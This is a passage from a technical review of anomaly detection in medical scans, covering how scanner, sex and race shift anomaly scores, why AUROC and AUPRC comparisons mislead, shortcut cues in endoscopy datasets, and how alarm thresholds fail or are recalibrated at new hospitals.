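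Studies have also found differences between countries. In *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories*, a model built on Western data predicted the brain measurements of healthy Chinese people less accurately than a model built on Chinese data. *Multi-Racial Normative Data for Lobar and Subcortical Brain Volumes in Old Age* reports that Korean and Caucasian norms may be incompatible. In that study, volumes differed by ethnicity in nearly every brain region, but not in the ventricles, which change most with age. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of ancestry, because people in different countries are usually scanned on different machines, and their diets, incomes and medical care differ.

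*Evidence for embracing normative modeling* describes widely used models whose training data probably contain too many people of European ancestry. The developers could not include race because many of the contributing sites had not supplied it. Without that information, developers cannot check how well the training set covers each racial group or count false alarms by race.

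## Higher scores and poorer detection are separate effects

A change of scanner or population can shift everyone's anomaly score by about the same amount (a score offset) or bring the scores of healthy and ill people closer together (a loss of separation). An upward offset causes false alarms even though the detector still ranks patients as well as before. A loss of separation makes the ranking worse, which no choice of threshold can repair. In many published tests, the healthy and ill scans come from different sources, so the results cannot be used to distinguish the two effects.

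### Four invented hospitals

Suppose a detector is trained on healthy scans from hospital A, then tested on four healthy and four ill people at each of hospitals A, B, C and D. At B, the scanner adds 4 points to every anomaly score. At C, the disease adds 1 point instead of 3. At D, both happen.

| Hospital | Healthy scores | Ill scores | AUROC within the hospital | AUROC against A's healthy people |
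|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13, 15, 17, 19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B (offset) | 14, 16, 18, 20 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| C (loss of separation) | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 11, 13, 15, 17 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| D (both) | 14, 16, 18, 20 | 15, 17, 19, 21 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

In hospital A, the ill person scores higher than the healthy person in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. As in the earlier example with two patient groups, the extra points leave the AUROC within hospital B unchanged. But a threshold of 16.5, which flags no healthy people in A, flags half of the healthy people in B.

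The last column shows the results when a study takes its healthy people from A and its ill people from elsewhere. The AUROC for B rises to 1.00 because the scanner's 4 points now count as if disease had caused them. The result for D is more misleading because the detector is worse at recognising disease there than in A but appears better.

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, a formula describes all four cases:

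AUROC = Φ( (gap + offset) / (σ√2) )

The gap is the difference between the average scores of ill and healthy people from the same source. The offset is the difference between the average scores of healthy people from the two sources, and it is zero if the whole test uses one source. Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below v. Separation depends on the gap relative to σ, so a scanner that makes scores twice as variable reduces separation as much as one that halves the gap.

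An offset can also be negative, which lowers the scores of ill people from that source and makes them look healthier than they are. A test that mixes sources then underestimates the detector's performance.

### Changing one factor at a time

In *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) measured both effects on real scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that includes both healthy people and patients and records their sex, race and scanner. They trained a variational autoencoder on 434 scans of healthy white women, all from 3-tesla Siemens machines. They added two terms to the usual loss to make the reconstructions more realistic.

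For the baseline, they tested the model on 122 other scans of healthy women from the same group and 131 scans of white women with Alzheimer's disease, also from Siemens machines. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, which widens the ventricles and the deep groove at its side. In the example they show, the reconstruction partly reversed this shrinkage, so the affected areas stood out in the anomaly map. Detection was still weak, with an AUROC of 0.65.

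They then changed the scanner manufacturer, the patients' sex or their race. For each change, they compared the new group's ill scans with those of the original healthy women, which they call "naive" detection, and with those of healthy people from the new group, which they call "true" detection. The gap and the offset in the table are estimates, in standard deviations, calculated from the two AUROCs using the formula above.

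| Ill scans from | AUROC against the original healthy women | AUROC against healthy people of the same group | Estimated gap | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Philips scanners | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| GE scanners | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.16 |
| Men | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.42 | +1.15 |
| Black women | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Asian women | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.35 |

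The men's scores show a large upward offset. The detector appears to detect Alzheimer's in men very well when they are compared with healthy women (0.87), but it does slightly worse than at baseline when they are compared with healthy men (0.62). By the estimate in the table, being male raised the score about twice as much as Alzheimer's did in the women. A healthy man would score higher than a random healthy woman about 79% of the time, compared with 65% for a woman with Alzheimer's. With a threshold set on women, such a detector would therefore raise many false alarms in healthy men. Men also had more false positives than women in the brain benchmark.

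On GE machines, separation was the same as at baseline, and the lower figure of 0.60 comes from a small downward offset. On Philips machines, the detector barely separated ill from healthy people in either comparison. Neither manufacturer's machines produced the upward offset that would cause false alarms, unlike the unfamiliar scanners in the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues. The effect of a scanner change evidently depends on the scanners and the detector.

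### How firm these differences are

Bercea and colleagues conclude that scanner, sex and race all cause significant bias, but they give no margins of error for the AUROCs. A standard approximation, which treats every scan as independent, gives these 95% intervals for the comparisons within a group:

| Group | Ill scans | Healthy scans | AUROC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 | 122 | 0.65 | 0.58–0.71 |
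| Philips scanners | 73 | 171 | 0.55 | 0.47–0.63 |
| GE scanners | 36 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.53–0.76 |
| Men | 188 | 480 | 0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Black women | 16 | 103 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Asian women | 8 | 18 | 0.74 | 0.51–0.96 |

With only 16 scans of ill Black women and 8 of ill Asian women, the results by race are compatible with a large loss of separation, no change or a gain. These are counts of scans, so there may have been fewer patients. The loss of separation on Philips scanners falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the loss in men could easily be due to chance. The score offset in men is the only effect here that clearly exceeds sampling error.

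The groups also differed in more than the factor under study. The ill women scanned on Philips and GE machines differed significantly in age from those in the baseline group. Those scanned on GE machines also differed in the volume of the hippocampus, a structure that Alzheimer's shrinks, so their disease may have been at a different stage. Some of the apparent scanner effect could therefore come from differences between patients.

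The team checked whether age or the volume of the ventricles, hippocampus or whole brain could explain men's larger residuals. In men, age, ventricle volume and brain volume were all related to the residuals and distributed differently than in the baseline patients. But men had larger residuals even compared with women in the same range of these measurements. Larger heads or ventricles alone therefore don't seem to explain the offset, and the researchers suspect a cause they did not measure.

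The training set contained no men, so the experiment measures the effect of leaving a group out completely. It doesn't show how many men the training set would need before the offset disappeared. Nobody ran the reverse experiment, training on men and testing on women, which would show whether men are harder to reconstruct in general or only when the training set leaves them out.

### Why the AUPRC losses look so large

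The paper's most striking figures are within-group AUPRC losses of 84% for Philips scanners, 69% for men and 330% for Black women. AUPRC cannot fall below zero, so it cannot lose more than 100% of its value. The paper gets 330% because it divides each change by the new value instead of the baseline. By the usual calculation, AUPRC for Black women fell by 77%, from 0.65 to 0.15.

Even the corrected percentages reflect both the detector's performance and the share of ill people, which changed along with the group. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to that share. The share was 52% at baseline, 30% for Philips scanners, 28% for men and 13% for Black women, so AUPRC would have fallen even if the detector had worked equally well in every group.

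Suppose a threshold flags 50% of ill people and 30% of healthy people. If half of the test group is ill, 63% of the people flagged are ill. If 13% are ill, only 20% of those flagged are, although the detector treats each ill or healthy person exactly as before. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two measures so that this dependence is visible:

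AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[ FPR(t) / F(t) ]

Here t is the score of a random ill person and E is the average over all ill people. FPR(t) is the share of healthy people who score above t, F(t) is the share of all people who do, and π is the share of people in the test set who are ill. AUPRC, unlike AUROC, depends on π, both directly and through F(t).

With normally distributed scores, these formulas also predict what AUPRC would have been if separation had stayed at its baseline level and only the share of ill people had changed:

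| Group | Share of ill scans | AUPRC expected from composition alone | AUPRC measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Philips scanners | 30% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| GE scanners | 34% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Men | 28% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Black women | 13% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Asian women | 31% | 0.44 | 0.68 |

By this estimate, composition accounts for about three quarters of the fall for Philips scanners and nearly nine tenths for men and Black women. The paper reports an 8% loss for GE scanners, but the measured value is higher than composition alone would predict.

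Bercea and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that AUROC was too optimistic and AUPRC more robust for imbalanced data, because AUPRC fell sharply in some comparisons where AUROC stayed the same. Their clearest example is the naive comparison for Asian women, where AUROC stayed at its baseline of 0.65 while AUPRC fell to 0.10, a loss of 572% by the paper's method. But that test contained 8 ill scans and 122 healthy ones, so an unchanged detector would be expected to have an AUPRC of about 0.11.

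Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of this belief and found that authors often repeat it without a citation, or cite papers that contain no argument for it. They show that AUROC gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, whereas AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. AUPRC's weighting can be useful when a hospital can follow up only a few alarms. AUPRC is also suitable for assessing how many flagged voxels belong to a lesion, as long as the test set stays the same.

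Choosing between detectors by their overall AUPRC can also disadvantage groups in which disease is rare. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of the first group and 1% of the second were positive cases. Selecting changes that raised AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the first group, and in a more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the ranking in the second. Selecting by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, none of them medical images, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases but tended to agree with the simulation where the rates differed more.

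Benchmarks can differ even more in composition than the groups in ADNI. *BMAD* (2023) and the benchmark by Cai and colleagues both use chest X-rays from a pneumonia-detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America. Cai and colleagues test on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal images, so guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.50. *MADJEPA* (2026) lists 781 normal and 16,413 abnormal images in BMAD's test set, so guessing gives 0.95.

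A fair comparison of AUPRC between groups would need the same share of ill people in each. Keeping only 19 of the 131 scans of ill people in the baseline test would have lowered their share to 13%, the same as in the test for Black women. Repeating this with many random selections of 19 scans would also have shown how much the result varies with so few ill people.

### High scores without seeing the disease

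The offset in men inflated a modest result. In other test sets, images of healthy and ill people differ so much that a detector can tell them apart without responding to the disease.

The best-documented example is Hyper-Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images from a Norwegian hospital. *Constrained Contrastive Distribution Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localisation* (2021) selected 2,100 normal images, which show landmarks of the bowel or a clean bowel wall. It used 1,600 of them for training and tested on the other 500 and 1,000 images of polyps. Several later papers used the same dataset to compare detectors.

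Meissen, Lagogiannis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Domain Shift as a Confounding Variable in Unsupervised Pathology Detection* that much of the performance on this dataset comes from differences other than polyps. Meissen explains on a web page about the paper that the doctor steers the endoscope through the bowel during a normal examination, but moves in for a closer look on finding a polyp, which changes the camera's orientation and the lighting. According to Bercea and colleagues, the detectors still performed excellently after Meissen's team removed the polyps from the error maps, so the rest of each image was enough to tell the groups apart.

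Cai and colleagues found an even simpler clue in the thumbnail at the lower left corner, which is always green in the normal images but black or missing in most polyp images. A detector could therefore separate most of the images using only that corner, which helps explain why their plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.995. They also point out that the polyps are large and have clear edges, which may account for part of the score.

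Hyper-Kvasir is still in use. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 on it for a detector that also learns from ten examples of anomalies. It is hard to know how much of such a score depends on the polyps without a test that hides them.

The second example comes from *What do we learn?*, Bercea's earlier paper on chest X-ray autoencoders that can also reconstruct quite different images. Its test images included head CT, breast MRI and handwritten digits. One model, a spatial autoencoder, reproduced such images quite accurately, but its residuals still separated the six other image types from chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.92 for chest CT and at least 0.99 for the other five.

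The researchers suggested that differences in brightness range or background might explain this. Bercea and colleagues (2023) describe the earlier result more firmly, as near-perfect detection based solely on background pixels. The earlier paper did not test the background separately, so the background explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated.

The same type of model did poorly when it had to find disease within chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.56 for both COVID-19 and lung opacity, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia. Its AUPRC for COVID-19 was higher, at 0.84, but guessing would have scored 0.78 if the test included all 3,616 COVID-19 images in the collection alongside the 1,019 healthy images it used.

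### What a sound test needs

A test of disease detection needs images of healthy and ill people that come from the same scanners and share the same settings, processing and selection method. An offset then raises or lowers both groups' scores alike and cannot be mistaken for disease. Taking all the images from one hospital does not guarantee this match, since the Hyper-Kvasir images came from a single hospital and still differed in camera position and lighting.

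Suitable data are scarce. In 2021, Heer and colleagues knew of no public brain MRI dataset with both healthy scans and scans with lesions, so they added artificial lesions to healthy scans to get both from the same source. Cai and colleagues use tumour-free slices from tumour patients as normal examples in one of their datasets, but tumours appear more often in the central slices of the brain, so a detector could do well by giving those slices higher scores. They therefore recommend the dataset mainly for outlining tumours, not for deciding which slices are abnormal.

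In another of their datasets, they only partly follow their own advice to avoid differences unrelated to disease. The slices without tumours come from two collections, and the slices with tumours come from one of those and a third collection. *Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the benchmark's datasets and processing unchanged, so its results are comparable with earlier ones, but its data have the same mixture of sources.

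Training and test scans can come from different sources without biasing the comparison between test scans with and without lesions. *BMAD*'s liver CT test uses healthy livers from one collection for training and slices from another for testing. *BMAD* avoids training on lesion-free areas of the second collection because lesions can change the shape of the surrounding liver. All the test slices come from the second collection, so a difference between collections that changes every anomaly score by the same amount does not affect AUROC. However, the slices without lesions come from patients with liver lesions, so they are a poor basis for estimating false alarms in healthy people.

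Researchers can also check an existing test for hidden differences by reversing them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) does this for models trained to recognise a disease. It uses the original test set, a balanced set in which the disease and an irrelevant trait are unrelated, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images have combinations of disease and trait that were rare in training. A model that relies on the disease should perform about equally well on all three.

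The same idea works for anomaly detectors. In the invented hospitals, the AUROC is 1.00 when A's healthy people are compared with B's ill people, and 0.38 when B's healthy people are compared with A's ill people. Within either hospital, it is 0.81. The gap between the two mixed results reveals the score offset between the hospitals.

The within-hospital AUROC can't measure false alarms by itself, because it stays at 0.81 however large the offset becomes. A test should also compare healthy people from the new source with healthy people from the original one, as Heer and colleagues did with brain slices. In that comparison, an AUROC well above 0.5 indicates an upward offset.

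The healthy group in such a comparison should include images with the imperfections common in clinical practice. In *What do we learn?*, healthy chest X-rays with implanted devices or written annotations often had larger residuals than images with small areas of disease. The paper suggests removing such images from the test set to assess the model accurately. Removing them is reasonable for studying how well the model reconstructs anatomy, but it would hide false alarms that patients with pacemakers would receive.

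## Why an alarm threshold does not carry over to another hospital

A hospital needs a single threshold to use a detector. Developers choose it using the scans they have, but the same threshold can flag several times as many healthy people at a new hospital.

### How developers choose a threshold

One way to set the threshold needs only healthy scans. Developers decide what share of healthy voxels or scans the detector may flag, then take the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Chen, You and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Lesion Detection via Image Restoration with a Normative Prior*, did this for voxels, using scans of 52 healthy people who were not in the training data. They did not set the threshold at the highest residual found in any healthy scan, because a detector with a threshold that high would miss too many lesions.

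On tumour scans, their best model reached a Dice score of 0.32 when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of healthy voxels, 0.45 at 5% and 0.42 at 10%. A threshold chosen using the tumour outlines gave 0.36, though it was chosen to maximise the difference between the true and false positive rates rather than the Dice score. The comparison still suggests that healthy scans alone can be enough to find a reasonable threshold.

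*Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities* (2025) sets its lowest threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of the intensities in normal slices. If those intensities were normally distributed, about 0.13% would exceed the threshold. Residuals tend to have a long tail of large errors at edges, so the actual share is probably higher.

The other approach is to pick the threshold that gives the best Dice score on validation scans from patients whose lesions have been outlined. Frotscher and colleagues did this with their 92 scans, and they acknowledge that it departs from the idea of learning from healthy scans only. This approach also sets no limit on false alarms in healthy people.

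### Why tuning on the test set flatters a detector

Frotscher and colleagues point out that choosing the threshold on the test scans themselves is like already knowing which disease the patient has. In their benchmark, the choice of threshold mattered most for small lesions, and for large ones it mattered only for some detectors, including PatchCore, ANDi and RIAD.

Baur and colleagues reported both kinds of result. For each test set they searched for the threshold with the best possible Dice score, then repeated the test with a threshold fixed on validation scans from their own multiple sclerosis dataset. These are the results for their variational autoencoder:

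| Multiple sclerosis scans | Best possible Dice | Dice at the home threshold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home dataset | 0.47 | 0.39 | 17% |
| MSLUB | 0.32 | 0.21 | 37% |
| MSSEG2015 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 22% |

Part of each loss comes from how the scores are calculated, since the best possible score pools the voxels of all patients and the other score averages over patients. This difference applies to all three datasets, but the loss was larger on the two unfamiliar ones.

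Tuning also helps some detectors more than others, so it can change which one looks best. In *MIRTO*, a protocol for evaluating anomaly detectors, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) tested four detectors on 312 tumour patients. They set each threshold on 24 other patients so that the detector would wrongly flag at most a given volume of tissue on average. They then compared the results with those from a threshold set on the test patients themselves to wrongly flag exactly that average volume. For limits of 5 to 20 millilitres, the test-set threshold raised the Dice score by 0.02 to 0.07 for two of the detectors but made almost no difference for a third, UCCD.

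This was due to chance in the 24 patients. One of the two detectors that gained was the guided diffusion model. Its validation threshold was stricter than intended, so it wrongly flagged only 12.9 millilitres on average when the limit was 20. UCCD scored 0.020 higher than the guided diffusion model at the validation thresholds, but the difference disappeared when both detectors wrongly flagged the same volume.

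Studies of ordinary classifiers show that the effect of choosing a threshold on the test set depends on the data. On X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia, *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found that the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.083 higher with a threshold chosen on the test labels than with one chosen on validation data. The results for *CARE-X* (2026), a chest X-ray model, changed by at most 0.038 when its developers stopped choosing and testing thresholds on the same images. They had 1,047 X-rays, and both halves of the comparison came from the same collection. Tuning on the test set does the most harm when that set differs from the data that should have been used to choose the threshold, as it does when a detector moves to a new hospital.

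### What higher scores do to the number of alarms

Suppose the scores of healthy scans follow a normal distribution, and the developers set the threshold so that 5% of healthy scans at home exceed it. It then lies 1.645 standard deviations above the healthy average. If a new scanner raises every score by d standard deviations, the share of healthy scans flagged is

false positive rate per scan = 1 − Φ(1.645 − d)

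| Rise in scores (standard deviations) | Flagged, threshold set for 5% | Flagged, threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |

A stricter threshold flags fewer healthy scans in every row, but its false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor when scores rise. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, a 5% false-alarm rate becomes about five times as large and a 1% rate about nine times as large. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation is one and a half times as large at the new hospital, the 5% threshold flags 14% of healthy scans.

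In the Alzheimer's experiment by Bercea and colleagues, healthy men's anomaly scores were an estimated 1.15 standard deviations higher than healthy women's. A threshold that flagged 5% of the healthy women would flag about 31% of the healthy men.

How useful an alarm is to a doctor depends on how many patients are ill. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill and the detector finds 16 of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 healthy patients, so 16 of 65 alarms (25%) are correct. With a rate of 26%, it flags 255 healthy patients, so only 16 of 271 alarms (6%) are correct. If the scanner also raises the scores of ill patients, the detector may find 19 of the 20, but that raises the share of correct alarms to only 7%.

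A threshold can fail even without a change of hospital. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested two classifiers on head CT slices, with thresholds chosen to find at least 90% of the lesion slices in the validation data. On test slices from the same collection, the better classifier found 98% to 100% of the lesion slices, depending on the image setting, but it also flagged 63% to 95% of the slices without a lesion.

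### From flagged voxels to flagged people

The number of people who get an alarm also depends on where the flagged voxels lie and on the rule for when they trigger one. A common safeguard is to ignore small clusters. For example, Baur and colleagues discarded any connected group of fewer than 8 voxels.

Suppose a detector processes scans of 100 healthy brains, each with a million voxels, and flags 10,000 voxels, or 0.01% of the total. It classifies a scan as abnormal if at least 10 flagged voxels are connected.

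| Where the 10,000 flagged voxels lie | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|
| 100 isolated voxels in every brain | 0 of 100 |
| One cluster of 10,000 in a single brain | 1 of 100 |
| One cluster of 100 in every brain | 100 of 100 |

A minimum cluster size filters out false alarms caused by noise, which appear as isolated voxels. It does not filter out those caused by a change in brightness or a shifted brain edge, because these produce connected voxels.

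The best measurements of this step come from voxel-based morphometry, an older statistical method that does not reconstruct the scan. It compares one person's brain with those of a control group at each voxel, typically by the amount of grey matter. In *When the Single Matters more than the Group (II)*, Scarpazza, Nichols and colleagues (2016) cite their earlier finding that up to 93.5% of healthy people appeared to have too much grey matter in at least one region. The threshold was supposed to limit this to 5%, and the rule already ignored clusters of fewer than 10 voxels. The method assumed normally distributed data, and even modest departures from normality cause errors when one side of the comparison has only one person.

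The new test solves the problem by ranking people instead of relying on the assumption. It treats each of 101 people (the patient and 100 controls) in turn as the patient and records how extreme that person's most unusual voxel is. It raises an alarm only if the real patient ranks among the most extreme 5%. With this test, 2% to 8% of healthy people had a false positive, depending on the dataset and settings. But all the people in each comparison came from the same site, and a healthy patient from a different scanner could easily rank among the most extreme 5%.

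Martin, Winston and colleagues (2017), in *Voxel‐based magnetic resonance image postprocessing in epilepsy*, compared four versions of the method on 50 healthy people from a single scanner. At a threshold meant to flag one healthy voxel in 10,000, the version based on FLAIR images flagged 32% of the people, and two based on T1 images flagged all of them. With a threshold corrected for the number of voxels, the versions flagged between 10% and 68% of the people, but the FLAIR version then found 55% of the patients with a proven malformation of the cortex, down from 73%.

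Reconstruction-based detectors show the same unevenness between people. In tests by Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 13 to 19 millilitres of tissue per patient, within the limit of 20. But each detector exceeded that limit in 16% to 30% of patients, and its worst case was between 210 and 604 millilitres. These tumour patients came from the same collection as the validation scans, so a new hospital or population does not explain the excess.

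### Resetting the threshold on local healthy scans

The obvious remedy is to choose the threshold again at the new hospital, without retraining the model:

1. Collect scans of people without disease, taken on the scanner and with the settings that the hospital will use. A radiologist confirms that they are healthy.
2. Run the unchanged detector on them, with the same image processing and the same rule for combining voxels, to get one score per scan.
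3. Sort the scores and set the threshold so that only the permitted share lies above it.
4. Check the rate on further healthy scans, and repeat the procedure after any change to the scanner or its software.

The scans used to set the threshold should come from people like the hospital's patients. A threshold set on scans of young volunteers who lie still would be too low for older patients who move.

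With few scans, the result is uncertain. For 60 scans and a target of 5%, the threshold is the third-highest score, so two of the 60 lie above it. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee use a known statistical result to describe the false positive rate that such a threshold will have in future patients. If n is the number of scans and the threshold is the k-th lowest score, the rate follows a Beta distribution:

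rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k)

The formula assumes that future healthy patients resemble those in the sample. It gives these ranges for a target of 5%:

| Local healthy scans | Scans above the threshold | Average rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.1%–17.6% |
| 60 | 2 | 4.9% | 1.0%–11.5% |
| 500 | 24 | 5.0% | 3.3%–7.1% |

With fewer than 19 scans, the method cannot meet a 5% target for false alarms even on average. With 60 scans, about four in ten hospitals would have a true false-alarm rate above 5%. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee checked the formula with 1,000 random samples of 24 patients and a target of 10%, and the results matched it closely.

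A hospital that wants more certainty can use the highest of the 60 scores as its threshold, which gives a 95% probability that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%. But this threshold is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the healthy average instead of 1.645, so the detector misses more disease.

How much recalibration can fix depends on what the new scanner changed. In the next example, ill people at the home hospital score on average 2.5 standard deviations higher than healthy people, and that hospital's threshold flags 5% of healthy people.

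| Hospital | Healthy flagged, home threshold | Ill detected, home threshold | Ill detected after resetting to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| All scores 1 higher | 26% | 97% | 80% |
| Ill only 1.5 above healthy | 5% | 44% | 44% |
| Both changes | 26% | 80% | 44% |

Resetting the threshold fully corrects a uniform rise in scores, but it cannot restore lost separation between the scores of healthy and ill people. In the last row, the home threshold still detects 80% of ill people, as it does at home, because the rise in scores offsets the lost separation. The weaker detection appears only after the reset, and the hospital needs some scans of ill patients as well as healthy ones to notice it.

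*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) resets a classifier's threshold using 48 to 102 labelled images of eyes with and without glaucoma from the new dataset. It chooses the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Such a sample is harder to assemble for a detector of unknown diseases, and a threshold that suits the diseases in the sample may not suit others.

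Some methods adjust the threshold without labels by keeping the share of flagged cases the same as at the original hospital. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested this on classifiers that look for dividing cells in microscope images. On a new scanner, the adjustment raised one classifier's F1 score from 0.725 to 0.760. When the researchers reduced the share of dividing cells to 20%, compared with 32% to 45% on the original scanners, the adjustment lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.566.

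An anomaly detector would have the same problem. The detector in the 1,000-patient example flags 6.5% of patients at its home hospital. If it flagged the same share at a specialist clinic where 30% of patients are ill, it would find at most 22% of the ill patients.

*IterMask3D* sets a separate threshold for each scan. The detector shrinks its mask by 1% of the brain volume at a time and measures how the error at the edge of the mask changes. A sudden jump suggests that the mask has reached an anomaly, so the detector uses that point as the threshold. A uniform rise in residuals should therefore matter less. How many false alarms this prevents depends on how often healthy scans have a similar jump, for example at a badly cut brain edge.

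### Separate thresholds by scanner, age or sex

If a hospital needs its own threshold because its scores are higher, so does a group of patients within the hospital whose scores are higher. Frotscher and colleagues suggest setting thresholds by scanner, protocol or demographic traits, because their single threshold produced very different false positive rates in different groups of healthy people.

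Lotfinia and colleagues used a shared threshold for all patients in their chest X-ray classifiers. Among patients under 40 in the Boston data, a typical classifier flagged 28 of 100 X-rays without the disease in White patients and 13 of 100 in Hispanic or Latino patients. It also found 70% of disease cases in White patients but only 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients. Both differences would be expected if Hispanic or Latino patients simply received lower scores. A lower threshold for them would bring both rates closer to those of White patients.

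Lotter used a different threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced a gap in missed disease between race groups. Lotfinia and colleagues cite this work but did not test separate thresholds. Separate thresholds are less promising for age because, within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models also ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, and changing a threshold does not change how well a model ranks patients.

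In their study of chest X-rays, Meissen and colleagues raise three objections to setting a separate threshold for each group. Hospitals often don't know which group a patient belongs to, especially in older records. Each added trait also multiplies the number of thresholds and leaves fewer scans for setting each one. With three scanners, four age bands and two sexes, a hospital needs 24 thresholds. At 60 healthy scans per threshold, it needs 1,440 scans. A hospital with only 60 healthy scans in total would have two or three per group.

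The problem of missing records is most serious for race. Image files normally store the scanner model, and hospitals know their patients' ages, so thresholds by scanner are the easiest to defend. Instead of dividing patients into small groups, a hospital can also estimate how the average healthy score changes with age and set the threshold a fixed distance above that average. This uses all the scans at once, but it fails if the curve is wrong for the oldest patients, who are usually the fewest.

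A higher threshold for a group also makes disease in that group easier to miss. If some "healthy" older people in the calibration sample have undiagnosed disease, their scores raise the threshold for everyone of that age, and some of the drop in alarms then comes from missed disease.

### Clinical studies and the harm of false alarms

Clinical studies could measure how often a detector with a fixed threshold flags healthy patients, but they often report other measures. *Automated Detection of Ischemic Stroke and Subsequent Patient Triage* reports an AUROC of 0.98 for telling normal head CTs from those with signs of stroke. The average anomaly score was 0.26 for normal scans and 0.91 for the others. The standard deviation of the normal scans' scores was 0.25, almost as large as their average, so some of them must have scored well above it. The averages and the AUROC don't determine how many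 normal scans would exceed a given threshold, let alone on another hospital's scanner. The study does count inconclusive results in healthy patients as false positives, which is sensible because a doctor still has to look at them.

*Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* is closer to the situation in a new hospital. Its model learned only from normal head CTs, and the external test used consecutive emergency patients with neurological symptoms, scanned on various machines with various protocols. The study describes performance as moderate but consistent across the internal and external data. Consistent ranking is encouraging, but false alarms can still rise sharply, as in the example of the invented hospitals.

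Meissen and colleagues list the harms of false positives as unnecessary tests and their costs, unnecessary treatment, psychological distress and loss of trust in the model. For costs and distress, they cite studies of cancer screening, including one on the long-term effects of false alarms in mammography. A falsely flagged brain scan may do more or less harm than a false alarm in cancer screening, depending on whether a radiologist dismisses it before the patient hears about it.

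Even then, false alarms take up the radiologist's time. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the 65 alarms in the example with 1,000 patients take about 11 hours, and the 271 alarms take about 45 hours. If radiologists read flagged scans first, false alarms also delay the patients the detector is meant to help, because the 16 ill people it finds are in the priority queue with 255 healthy people instead of 49.

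## Making scans from different hospitals comparable

Harmonisation changes the scans, or measurements derived from them, so that data from several scanners look as if they came from one. If it works, healthy people at a new hospital get about the same anomaly scores as healthy people at the old one, so the detector can keep its threshold. *Image harmonization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recommends harmonisation as the last preparation step, after bias correction, brightness scaling, skull removal and alignment.

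The simplest methods rescale a scan's brightness, while the most powerful use a neural network to redraw the whole image. Methods that can change a scan more can remove more of the differences between scanners, but also more signs of disease.

### Scaling the brightness

Z-score scaling sets each scan's mean brightness to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so a large lesion also changes the values of healthy tissue. *Advancing brain MRI assessment using generative models* (Beizaee, 2025) describes another standard method, WhiteStripe, which is less affected by lesions. It finds the peak that normal white matter forms in the scan's histogram, the count of voxels at each brightness, and rescales the scan so that this tissue has a fixed value. In the earlier min–max example, where one bright vessel darkened the whole brain, WhiteStripe would have given white matter the same value on both scanners.

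Scaling removes differences that affect all tissues alike. It doesn't correct the contrast between tissues, so if white matter matches but grey matter is at 0.56 instead of 0.50, a residual of 0.06 remains. Scaling also leaves noise relative to signal, sharpness, distortion and uneven brightness unchanged.

The remaining scanner differences can reduce accuracy. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) applied skull removal, bias correction, alignment and WhiteStripe to T1-weighted scans. A network trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease on Philips scans then correctly classified 85% of other Philips scans, but only 71% of GE and Siemens scans. The same kind of network trained on GE scans was 86% accurate both on other GE scans and on scans from the other manufacturers, so the loss in accuracy depends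 on which scanners are involved.

### Histogram matching

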